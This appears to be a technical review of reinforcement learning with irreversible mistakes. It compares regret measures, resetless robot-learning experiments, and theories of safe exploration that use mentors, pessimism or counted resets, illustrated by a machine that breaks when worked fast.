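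On the safe machine, an agent that always works carefully gives up 100 − 80 = 20 in discounted value at every step, so its deviation regret against fast work never vanishes. An agent that always works fast has no regret on the safe machine and vanishing regret on the dangerous one, so it meets the standard on both. Any other learner that meets the standard on the safe machine can work carefully on only a vanishing share of steps, and the earlier impossibility proof shows that such a learner almost certainly breaks the dangerous machine. If the set of deviations includes constant fast work, an agent can therefore achieve vanishing regret in every environment only by taking the ruinous risk.

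The result also depends on γ. At γ = 0.9, fast work is worth 9.17 and careful work 8, so even on the dangerous machine the careful worker has a regret of 1.17 at every step, while the agent that breaks the machine has no regret. Elelimy and colleagues point out that γ matters here, unlike in the earlier argument that it cannot change how policies rank. That argument averages values over the long-run share of time spent in each state, and Elelimy and colleagues don't assume these shares exist.

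### The path not taken

Policy regret evaluates the comparison policy on the history that policy would have produced. Elelimy and colleagues trace it to a 2012 paper by Arora, Dekel and Tewari. For the machine, it equals fixed-start regret, so always working fast has a policy regret of 0.8T − 100 against careful work. Elelimy and colleagues reject policy regret partly because an agent cannot know which worlds another policy would have led to, whereas deviation regret requires only a comparison within the worlds the agent did encounter.

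Arora and colleagues objected in 2018 that this kind of comparison has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts to what the agent does. Elelimy and colleagues reply that the interpretation is clear, since the comparison measures how much the agent would have preferred the deviation in the situations it actually faced. They consider it "at least debatable" whether that is natural. They note that some methods for learning about one policy while following another make the same choice, and that in some games, if this kind of regret vanishes, policy regret does too.

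The comparison still includes rewards that the agent never received, but the agent can estimate them from the rewards it did receive. It weights the rewards that followed its actions over the evaluation horizon by the probability that the deviation would choose those actions, divided by the probability that the agent would. For example, if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between careful and fast work, five careful steps in a row get a weight of 2⁵ = 32 in the five-step estimate for constant careful work, and any run with a fast step gets a weight of zero. Elelimy and colleagues prove that such estimates converge on the true regret if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability c at every step. On the unrepaired machine, that condition guarantees a breakdown, after at most 100/c steps on average, or 10,000 steps when c = 0.01. An agent can have low deviation regret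 without exploring like this, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that its estimates converge on the true regret.

Their other main reason is that the measure needs no assumption about the environment. Theorists who study repeated choices against an adversary make similar claims in hindsight, such as that a learner did nearly as well as the single best option would have. By contrast, if the agent cannot move freely around its environment, average reward may mostly reflect how lucky it was to end up in a good part.

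Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the case against policy regret with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the starting state and 1 in the other, and switching in either direction gives −10. An agent that never leaves the starting state gets a discounted return of 4. But it would do badly if the other state turned out to be very rewarding, so a learner has to explore. Once it has switched, its return from then on is 2 if it stays and −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8 if it switches back. They ask whether it still makes sense to compare this agent with one that never left.

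The example is persuasive, but its agent can switch back at any time and stays only because γ is low. For any γ above 11/12 (about 0.917), switching back is better, and Elelimy and colleagues say that deviation regret and policy regret then coincide. If the machine is broken, the two differ at every γ because the agent can't return to a working machine.

Elelimy and colleagues also consider the concern that an agent could keep its regret low by reaching a state where it can't learn. They suggest lengthening the evaluation horizon over time, more slowly than T, so that missing a way out eventually counts as regret. This works for a machine that can be restarted with a long code, if the deviations include a policy that enters it, but not for a machine that has broken down permanently. Even without discounting, a horizon of √T steps limits the regret from each step on a working machine to 0.8√T.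 About 100 such steps add at most 80√T, so the average regret over T steps still approaches zero. Elelimy and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that an agent with no better deviation available is doing the best it can in the world it found itself in.

Elelimy and colleagues don't intend deviation regret to rank agents. Two agents produce different histories, so their regrets are measured in different situations. They call this a fair objection and think only a partial ordering is likely, but they argue that ranking by total reward also has faults. Suppose an agent's first action leads either to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to pick the easy game will score higher than one that picks Go and learns to win most of its games, although neither had any information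 when it chose.

This is a good reason not to blame an agent for a blind guess, but deviation regret treats an informed choice the same way. If an agent can read the breakdown rate on the machine's label and works fast anyway, its total regret is still about 2,975 and its average regret still approaches zero. Policy regret doesn't separate the two cases either, but it at least records the loss. To separate them, a measure would have to account for what the agent could have known before it acted.

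### Deviation regret for deployed systems

Behdin and colleagues suggest deviation regret as an alternative to average reward, which they rightly say is hard to interpret when irreversible failures divide an environment into parts. Two copies of one agent may get very different averages because one started in a better place or had better luck. Deviation regret doesn't penalise the unlucky copy for that.

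Average reward is still defined when a failure is permanent. In a finite decision process, a fixed policy has a gain, or long-run average reward, from each starting state, and the operator of a deployed system usually knows where it started. An agent that works the intact machine carefully has a gain of 0.8, while one that always works fast has a gain of 0. Deviation regret approaches 0 for both at γ = 0.99. The fast worker's average deviation regret is still about 3 after 1,000 steps, so the two can be distinguished over a short deployment, but the difference shrinks the longer the machine stays broken.

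Elelimy and colleagues say deviation regret isn't suited to comparing agents, and they expect that leaderboards may still need expected discounted return. That also makes it an odd choice for revealing differences between agents that average reward may hide. It is better suited to checking whether a system is adapting well to its present circumstances, as with the simulated swimmers, but a system that has destroyed its own machine would pass that check.

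## Experiments that take resets away

Robotics researchers have a practical reason to avoid resets. When a robot knocks an object off its table, somebody has to pick it up, and the robot learns nothing while it waits. Experiments since 2017 have made such interruptions much rarer. In nearly all of them, though, either the agent can recover from any mistake or someone still resets it when it can't.

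### Learning the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to bring the robot back to where it began. When the forward policy proposes an action, the reset policy assigns it a value. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value estimates the chance of getting back after the action. If the value is too low, the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over at once. If the reset policy repeatedly fails to get back, the experimenter restarts the simulation, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset.

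In three of the five simulated robot tasks, the robot could make a mistake that only a hard reset could undo. An arm could knock a puck out of its own reach, and a running robot and a walking robot could each go over a cliff. On the puck task, the method used half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. On the running task, it used about a tenth as many as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

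The veto has to be learned from failures. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or a similar one, and someone has reset it. With the machine that nobody repairs, the reset policy would learn that fast work is dangerous only when the machine broke down. Eysenbach and colleagues also count every hard reset as equally bad, although a robot that breaks a wine glass does more damage than one that pushes a block out of reach.

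The veto also blocks irreversible moves that do no harm. One small grid had two goals, and the agent could leave only one of them after reaching it. The forward policy favoured neither goal, but the reset policy kept the agent away from the one it couldn't leave. Avoiding that goal makes sense for an agent that has to practise, but an agent that needed to reach a goal only once would lose nothing by choosing either.

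In another task, the agent has to swing a hanging ball into a cup. An agent with neither resets nor a reset policy failed to learn to catch the ball from below. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it got little practice at catching it. This behaviour is ideal by the standard of average reward, and it counts as a failure only because the test begins with the ball hanging down again, which measures the agent's readiness for a future reset.

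### When resets become rare

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) separates these two standards in a benchmark called EARL. The deployment score tests the learned policy from the usual starting states, and the continuing score is the average reward during training. The six simulated tasks include moving a mug, closing a door, inserting a peg and walking around a pen. EARL resets agents every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, whereas conventional training on the same tasks would reset them every 200 to 1,000.

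On three tasks, the final policies had the following deployment scores, where 1 is the maximum.

| Training | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare resets, standard algorithm | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, learned return policy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, practice goals of increasing difficulty | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Learning to return was thus enough for the mug and door tasks but made no progress on the peg task. Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets keep an agent near the start and the goal, while an agent left alone drifts into less useful regions. In the peg task, the peg got stuck around the goal box. Drifting also helped policies handle random starting positions. When the mug task started from such positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37% of its performance, while the two trained with rare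 resets lost 14% and 2%.

Algorithms can rank differently on the continuing score, which is average reward during training, than on the quality of their final policies. On the mug task, the standard algorithm had the worst final policy but the highest average reward during training, at 0.012 per step against 0.009 for the next best. The margin is small, and even the standard algorithm had the mug in place only about 1% of the time. But the reversal is easy to explain, because an agent that keeps taking the mug away to practise gives up reward while it does so.

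Sharma and colleagues also lengthened the gap between resets for a standard algorithm from 1,000 steps to 200,000. A simulated cheetah learned to run much less well, although running on an endless plane needs no resets. Each value estimate was based on the next, and the longer gap made this chain very long. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps, without resetting the cheetah, largely solved the problem. At each cut, the algorithm updated its estimate as if no reward followed, so its learning rule still worked in episodes. The same change didn't solve the problem for a simulated fish, which has to move away from a target it has reached before it can practise reaching it again.

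Sharma and colleagues call an environment reversible if it is ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. For environments that aren't reversible, where an agent can fail permanently, they propose giving the agent an action that requests human help and draws on a budget. When the budget runs out, the agent enters an absorbing state and training stops.

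Scheduled resets remove traps from the benchmark. Sharma and colleagues model occasional help as a small probability ε that the agent returns to a starting state at each step. Any ε above 0 makes a finite environment weakly communicating, because every state leads back to the start. A mistake loses more reward when resets are rarer, as with slower repairs to the machine, but it becomes permanent only when ε reaches 0.

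### One attempt at the task

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) scores an agent on a single attempt. Its motivating example is a rescue robot that has to find an object in a collapsed building without help, knowing only what the building was like before the disaster. The agent starts with data from a related environment, then has to finish the task in a changed one without any reset.

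In this setting, Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can never get stuck anywhere except in the state that marks success, so that it can "autonomously recover from any mistake". They modified one simulated robot, a two-legged cheetah, so that it could right itself, with difficulty, after flipping over. The assumption excludes irreversible accidents such as a real rescue robot falling down a shaft.

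The remaining problem is recovering from unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, QWALE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in the earlier data from states in the present attempt, giving more weight to earlier states with high estimated value. The agent then gets extra reward for reaching states that resemble the valuable ones, which guides it back from unfamiliar states. Chen and colleagues gave each method ten separate lives in each of four environments, with the following numbers of successes:

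| Method | Mug in a new place | Moving in wind | Running over hurdles | Two kitchen tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the earlier policy | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The same, with a bonus for exploring | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| QWALE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of further training to value estimates that are unreliable outside the earlier data. An agent that overestimates the value of an unfamiliar state may wander there for a very long time. In the wind task, for example, further training succeeded in one of ten lives. Exploring more didn't help in that task either, and it made results worse in the last two tasks.

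The agents had resets before their single life began. Chen and colleagues collected the earlier data by ordinary episodic training in the original environment, and all the methods in the table started from policies and value estimates learned there. This is a reasonable model of a robot that trains in a laboratory before deployment, but that training covers only the dangers present in the laboratory.

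The scoring also counts any attempt that hasn't succeeded after 200,000 steps as having taken 200,000, so a robot that needed a few more steps would get the same score as one that could never finish. In the wind task, QWALE took a median of about 1,700 steps and a mean of 61,000. The two failed attempts contributed 40,000 of that mean.

### Calling for help

The experiments in *When to Ask for Help* include states that the agent can't leave by itself. A simulated maze has trenches, a mug can end up beyond a boundary, a peg can fall off a table, and the cheetah can land on its back, unable to get up. The agent can ask for a reset in any of these states. The remaining assumption is that the best policy never needs to leave the region connected to the start.

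The algorithm, PAINT, has to learn which states are irreversible. At each reset, a human labels some states from the latest trial as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the human only needs to label a few. PAINT requests a label for the middle state of the trial, then for the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A trial of 200,000 steps needs about 18 labels. PAINT trains a classifier on these labels and requests a reset when the classifier rates the current state as more likely irreversible than not.

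PAINT also changes the reward, setting it slightly below the worst ordinary reward, by a margin m, at every step once the agent enters an irreversible state. In the machine example with γ = 0.9, a breakdown then has a value of −10m, and fast work becomes worse than careful work once m exceeds about 1.2. Without the margin, an agent that discounted this heavily would choose to work fast. The designer can therefore use the margin to correct for a discount factor that undervalues permanent loss, although the agent still has to learn which states to penalize.

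PAINT needed 80 resets to learn the mug task and 124 to learn the peg task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. It requested them less often as training went on. A rival method that couldn't request resets got only its 10 scheduled ones and made little progress. On the cheetah task, where the target running speed changed every 500 steps, PAINT needed about 750 resets.

These counts measure human labour, and by that measure the results are good. But with no human available, the task would have ended the first time the mug really crossed the boundary. For an agent on its own, what matters is how long it lasts before its first irreversible mistake. We can infer little about that from the total of 80 resets, some of which were scheduled and others of which may have been false alarms.

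In the maze, PAINT learned faster if the agent moved at random after concluding that it was in a trench, because it then saw more kinds of irreversible state. This exploration is useful only if help is available to get the agent out so that it can try again.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu's study of deep reinforcement learning in continuing tasks tests simulated robots with no resets, robots that return to the start when a fixed condition is met, and robots that can choose to reset. The first group has no permanent failures because it includes only robots that can get up again. In tasks where robots about to fall are sent back to the start, a fixed penalty of 10 points takes the place of permanent failure.

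The penalty for failure then determines whether the agent should avoid it. Suppose a breakdown of the machine carries a penalty of 10 points and is followed by an immediate reset. Fast work has a gain of 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9, so an agent that maximises average reward should keep working fast, even though this repeatedly breaks the machine. It should work carefully only if the penalty is above 20 points. If the designer sets the penalty too low, the agent cannot correct it from experience.

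### Worlds without resets

A test-bed can also remove every form of restart. *Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) is an infinite grid in which an agent moves around and collects items. The program creates new parts of the map as the agent approaches them. The agent sees only nearby squares but can smell items from further away, since scents spread and fade across the grid. An experimenter might give the agent 1 point for each jelly bean, take away 1 for each onion, and change these rewards over time.

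Platanios and colleagues do not let the agent start again or carry information from one world to another. They measure its reward per step over a moving window, partly to detect when it gets stuck and the rate falls to zero. But little in the standard world could ruin an agent. Walls and trees block its path without harming it. Eaten jelly beans are gone for good, so the exact state of the world never recurs, but the infinite map has plenty more. Experimenters can make collecting one item use up others, such as wood and metal for an axe, and an agent that wastes its wood has to find more.

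The test-bed has had limited influence. Bowling and Elelimy say that few have adopted environments of this kind, and that researchers often cut naturally continuing ones, such as simulated robots and Minecraft, into shorter pieces for training.

More recent tests focus on environments that change. Behdin and colleagues designed the Rusting Pendulum to compare continued learning with a fixed policy. The agent applies a turning force to a hinged rod to raise it upright and keep it there, while friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. One agent learns throughout a single run of 250,000 steps with no resets. The researchers copy its policy every 30,000 steps and run the copies without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies do as well as the agent that keeps learning. On the rusting one, the copies get worse as friction rises beyond the levels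 they trained on, and 30 repetitions show the same trend.

The rust never goes away, so the environment does change permanently, but the rust grows at the same rate whatever the agent does. The experiment therefore supports continued learning as a response to gradual decay, but it doesn't test the main danger of continued learning, which is that exploration can do permanent damage. A small design change, making the rust grow with the force applied, would test this, because an agent that experimented with violent swings would permanently stiffen the hinge.

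The simulated swimmers of Elelimy and colleagues also had no resets. They did fail badly, but the damage was in their networks, and their environment still allowed a recovery.

Behdin and colleagues call the lack of suitable benchmarks one of the main barriers to research on continual learning. According to their survey, existing benchmarks mostly add changes to older environments, for instance by switching between Atari games or altering the rewards. They cite a 2026 benchmark by Mohamed and colleagues, based on the online game Agar.io, as an example of one with gradual changes. They recommend big-world simulators, in which a finite agent always has more to learn, but such a world needn't contain anything an agent could permanently lose.

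### Testing agents on real traps

In all these studies, the researcher can start again even when the agent can't. Chen and colleagues ran ten lives for each method, Behdin and colleagues ran 30, and simulations in Jelly Bean World can be saved and loaded. Reliable comparisons require this repetition, and it doesn't help the agent if each life starts without memories of the others. But it lets researchers find out which method best keeps an agent alive and recommend it. Someone sending a single robot into a collapsed building can't find this out beforehand unless the simulated dangers match the real ones.

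The experiments also include too few lives to judge the risk of rare disasters. QWALE succeeded in all ten of its attempts at the hurdles, but an agent with a true failure rate of 25% would do the same about 6% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence would take about 300 lives without a failure, and many operators would want a much lower rate.

Adding a trap and running more lives wouldn't be enough. Suppose a benchmark gave each agent either the dangerous machine or its safe twin, without any sign of which it was, and counted broken machines. By the earlier proof, no agent could do well on both over a long enough run. Nothing an agent observed before a breakdown could help it tell which machine it had, so the scores would reflect how cautious the designers had made their agents.

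Learning can help only if there is some warning sign of the danger. The machine might vibrate more as it nears a breakdown, or resemble machines that broke in the agent's earlier training. Researchers could then vary how reliable the sign is and record how many agents break their first machine, without replacing the broken ones.

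## Formulations that let a mistake be permanent

A smaller group of theories keeps traps in the environment and counts the agent's losses from them. The example of the dangerous machine and its safe twin shows that an agent can't succeed in such an environment by learning only from its own experience, so each theory gives it something extra, such as a mentor to ask, prior knowledge of the environment, or resets that are counted.

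### Asking before acting

In the machine example, the agent can avoid fixed-start regret on either machine if it has a mentor who knows which one it is running. The agent asks once what to do with a working machine and from then on does what the mentor does, which is to work carefully on the dangerous machine and fast on its safe twin. It never has to try fast work to find out what happens.

One question is enough because the choice matters in only one state. Plaut and colleagues study environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never meet the same state twice and so can't look up an earlier answer. They want both the agent's average regret against the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero. The agent never sees its rewards, so it learns what to do only from the mentor's answers, though it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

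To use an old answer in a new state, the agent has to judge how similar the two states are. Plaut and colleagues treat states as points in a space of n dimensions. Write μ(s, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and m(s) for the mentor's action there. Their assumption, local generalization, is that for some constant L,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

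The left side compares two actions in state s, the one the mentor would choose there and the one the mentor chose in s′. If the two states are close, taking the mentor's action from s′ in s adds little risk.

Suppose the risk of a breakdown depends on the machine's temperature. A default algorithm, which predicts the mentor's choices, proposes fast work at 41 degrees. The agent finds the nearest temperature on record at which the mentor worked fast. If that is 40.5 degrees, which is within the similarity threshold of 1 degree, the agent works fast. If it is 36 degrees, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's choice, and records it. The agent also asks at random steps to train the default algorithm. By contrast, the robots in *When to Ask for Help* call for a reset once they seem stuck.

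### From predicting the mentor to avoiding traps

The proof has three stages, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one. The figures below are for one dimension and 100 million steps, with L = 1 and without constants or logarithmic factors.

1. If the agent heard the mentor's answer at every step, a standard algorithm would make very few wrong predictions, a number that grows only as the logarithm of T. The agent instead asks at about a million random steps. Each answer stands in for 100 steps, so the agent makes about 100 wrong predictions.
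2. The agent acts on a wrong prediction only if the state is within the similarity threshold of one on record. With a threshold of 0.0001, each wrong prediction adds at most 0.0001 to the probability of catastrophe, or about 1% over the whole run. Asking in unfamiliar states takes only about 10,000 further questions.
3. A catastrophe can cost the agent at most all of its reward, which is 100 million if rewards lie between 0 and 1. An added risk of 1% therefore costs at most about a million in expected reward, or 0.01 per step.

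The second stage requires the total added risk over a run to approach zero as the run gets longer. This is a stricter standard than most learning theory uses. It isn't enough for the average risk per step to approach zero, because a small risk at every step eventually ruins the agent. The agent meets the standard by choosing its threshold to suit the length of the run, T. In one dimension, the number of wrong predictions grows as T^(1/4) while the threshold shrinks as T^(−1/2), so the total risk shrinks as T^(−1/4).

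The agent's behaviour depends only on the states it meets and the mentor's answers, so it doesn't need a list of catastrophes. The second-stage bound therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. In the third stage, Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that capture the probability of entering any given set of states, which shows that the agent's states remain statistically close to those the mentor would have reached.

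They then divide regret into two parts. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in the states the agent visits. State-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have visited. The harm from breaking a machine counts as state-based regret, which current-state regret leaves out.

### The cost of many dimensions

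Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for multichain environments with infinitely many states. They also say that it is only barely sublinear when n is large. Leaving out constants again, the agent asks this often:

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question, over 100 million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
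|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 22% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 43% | 10²² |
| 100 | 91% | 10²⁰² |

At one step per second, 10²² steps take about 300 trillion years. Ten dimensions isn't many for a robot, which might need that many numbers just to describe its joint positions. As it stands, the theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in principle, but a mentor for a realistic robot would have to answer questions more or less permanently.

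This growth reflects how many questions it takes to cover a large space, not the presence of traps. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has exactly the same exponent, although it covers only environments where the agent can recover. An initial set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions considerably, and Plaut and colleagues suggest this as future work.

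A more serious worry is that similarity may mislead the agent. Suppose fast work is harmless up to 60 degrees and has a 1% chance of breaking the machine at any higher temperature. Two temperatures on either side of 60 can be arbitrarily close and still differ by 1% in risk, so no constant L satisfies the assumption. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the situation would place spots just below and just above 3 mm far apart.

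That is true, but whoever designs such a description has to know roughly where the danger begins. The agent needs only a way to measure its distance from the nearest recorded state, not the description. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. They also prove that some such assumption is necessary, because without local generalization even a mentor isn't enough to avoid catastrophe.

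### Doing better than the advisor

An agent that only imitates its mentor is as cautious as the mentor. If the mentor works carefully on the safe machine, so does the agent, and it loses 0.2 per step even though it has no regret against the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how an agent can do better than the person advising it.

At any step, Kosoy's agent can let an advisor act in its place and watch what the advisor does. The advisor can perform badly as long as, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward and it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability.

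The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each combining a model of the environment with a model of the advisor, and drops those that become too improbable. At regular intervals it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates the step to the advisor.

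Suppose the advisor works fast 10% of the time on the safe machine and never on the dangerous one. When the agent draws the dangerous hypothesis, it works carefully without asking, since the advisor might work carefully on either machine. When it draws the safe hypothesis, the best action is to work fast, but the agent delegates because the advisor would never work fast on a dangerous machine. If the advisor then works fast, the agent knows the machine is safe and can earn 1 per step from then on, while the advisor averages 0.82.

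If the advisor instead works carefully on 44 delegated steps in a row, the agent can conclude that the machine is dangerous, because this would happen less than 1% of the time on a safe one. The agent learns this without taking any risk. Working fast to get equally strong evidence would almost certainly have destroyed the machine.

Kosoy measures regret from the starting state, using discounted rewards with γ close to 1. If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth and the number of delegated steps grows about tenfold. The bound on the loss also grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so with ten times as many hypotheses, the horizon must be about a million times longer to give the same guarantee. The bound also includes a quantity closely related to the bias span, because the advisor protects the agent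 only from traps, not from recoverable mistakes.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and receives a record of somebody else following it, rather than asking what to do. In a large class of multichain environments, what the paper calls active regret grows as √T, while the number of steps in the requested records grows only as log T. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than two standard methods, UCRL and R-Max. For the machine, somebody would have to try working fast on a spare copy or in an accurate simulator, where a breakdown would do no harm. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bounds of both Kosoy and Maillard grow in proportion to the number of states, so neither covers an infinite state space.

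### Planning for the worst plausible case

A mentor supervising an agent may not recognise that a series of actions is leading to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020) raise this problem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They make the agent itself cautious and use the mentor to stop it from being too timid.

The agent keeps a probability for each of many possible models of the world, which may depend on the whole history. At each step it does the following:

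1. It takes its most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest value under any of these models is highest.
3. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead.

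Suppose the agent gives the dangerous machine a probability of 0.1 and the safe one 0.9, with γ = 0.99 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If β = 0.95, the agent considers both models. Careful work is worth 0.8 on either machine. Fast work is worth 1 on the safe machine but 0.50 on the dangerous one, so the agent works carefully. If β = 0.85, the agent considers only the safe model and works fast.

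With β = 0.95, a mentor can eventually lead the agent to work fast. If the agent expects the mentor to work fast, and the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers on about 9% of steps. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it doesn't treat the mentor's willingness to work fast as evidence of safety, and learns only from what happens afterwards. Once the machine has survived 75 of the mentor's fast steps, the agent's probability that the machine is dangerous falls below 5%, and the agent starts to work fast too. But a dangerous machine would survive that many steps 47% of the time, so β should be higher if a breakdown would be very serious.

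Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Both values are measured from the history the agent has reached, so an agent could permanently break a machine and still meet this guarantee. A separate theorem covers permanent harm. For any event in a chosen class, the designer can set up the models and β so that the agent probably won't cause the event unless the mentor already has. The designer doesn't have to specify which event to avoid.

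The theorem depends on the set of models as well as on β. If the agent has only the two machine models and γ = 0.9, fast work is worth 0.92 even on the dangerous machine, so no value of β makes the agent work carefully. To do so, the agent needs models in which a breakdown has worse consequences. The theorem also describes an agent that nobody could run in general, because its calculations are intractable. Too much pessimism can also be harmful, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

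### When the mentor is wrong or absent

A mentor's errors affect these theories in different ways. Suppose the mentor wrongly believes that the dangerous machine is safe. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to work fast and breaks it. The mentor would have broken it too, so the agent has little or no regret. This is a fair assessment of the agent, but it leaves out the damage to the owner's machine.

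Kosoy's agent relies more heavily on its advisor, since one slip by the advisor can mislead it completely. If the advisor works fast once on the dangerous machine, the agent rules out the hypothesis that the machine is dangerous, because that hypothesis gave the advisor zero probability of working fast. The machine survives that step 99% of the time, and the agent then works fast until the machine breaks. The guarantee doesn't apply because the advisor has broken its conditions, but a human advisor might well break them occasionally. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem allows for a mentor who causes a disaster, but only in the sense that it doesn't count that disaster as the agent's doing.

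The mentor also has to stay ready to answer before the agent acts, even if the agent asks only once a month. In Plaut and colleagues' result, questions become rarer but their total number keeps growing, and most of the urgent ones come when something unfamiliar happens. Their examples of mentors are a backup driver in an autonomous car and a doctor who supervises AI surgeons.

Plaut and colleagues would like to find ways to learn cautiously without a mentor. One suggestion is to learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as when someone becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. This requires small accidents that resemble large ones, and the machine has none because nothing goes wrong until it breaks.

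### Exploring only where there is a way back

Without a mentor, the agent has to know something about its environment beforehand. Moldovan and Abbeel give it a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible environments, and restrict it to exploration from which it can probably return. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy such that

P(the agent gets home after a recall at a random time) ≥ δ

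where the probability takes account of the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The same return policy has to serve in all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose the way home is up in one environment and left in another, and the agent can't tell which one it is in. A way home exists in both, but going out is still unsafe because the agent wouldn't know which way to take.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that an algorithm can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to leave.

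| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped exploration, although a rover that accepted more risk learned far more than the most cautious one. At a level of 1, safe exploration was impossible.

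The safety level doesn't limit the risk over the agent's whole life, because the algorithm replans after every step and treats the current state as its new home. Suppose the agent runs the dangerous machine and has a 1% chance of recall at each step. A plan to take one fast step and then work carefully has a 0.99 probability of ending with a working machine, so a level of 0.98 permits it, and permits it again at the next step. An agent with a continuing reason to work fast, such as a bonus for exploring, could keep doing so until the machine breaks. To prevent this, the designer would have to set a limit on total risk that doesn't reset when the algorithm replans.

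The constraint lowers the agent's reward when the best policy requires an irreversible step. Suppose a better machine, on which careful work yields a reward of 1, is behind a door that locks after the agent goes through. Going through is certain to raise the agent's gain from 0.8 to 1. But the agent can't come back, so any reasonable safety level forbids it, and the agent gets 0.2 less per step forever. *When to Ask for Help* rules out such cases by assuming that the best policy stays in the region connected to the start.

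Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can also require a minimum expected total reward instead of a return home. The agent could then go through the door, provided its belief already includes the reward from the machine on the other side. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires a set of states that the agent knows to be safe at the start. With high probability, its algorithm explores everything it can safely reach without getting stuck. That guarantee doesn't help an agent whose best option is to go through a one-way door.

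### Counting resets

Dai considers such methods too conservative for an agent that is supposed to learn, and objects that they require detailed knowledge of every environment the agent might face. He thinks they suit errors that nobody could repair even during training. For errors that an operator can repair, he proposes the counted reset action, which returns the agent to a fixed initial state and gives a reward of 0.

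If the agent can reset the broken machine in one step, fast work has a gain of 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with 0.8 for careful work. An agent that considers only reward should therefore work fast and use about 9,900 resets per million steps. If each reset reduces the reward by more than 19.2, careful work has the higher gain.

Dai treats the number of resets as a second kind of reward, which lets the designer compare policies without first deciding how much reward to subtract for each reset. Working fast earns more reward but uses more resets than working carefully, so neither is better on both measures. For problems with several kinds of reward, he develops a planning method that finds policies like these, which can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another.

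For learning, he modifies a classic algorithm to account for resets and calls the preliminary numerical results promising. His experiments track the agent's average reward, its total number of resets, and its resets within the best part of the environment, where a reset is wasted because the agent has nothing to escape from.

With the reset action, the broken state is no longer a trap. But an owner can use the number of resets to decide how many machines to set aside for training, and to check whether the agent has stopped breaking them before using it on an irreplaceable one.
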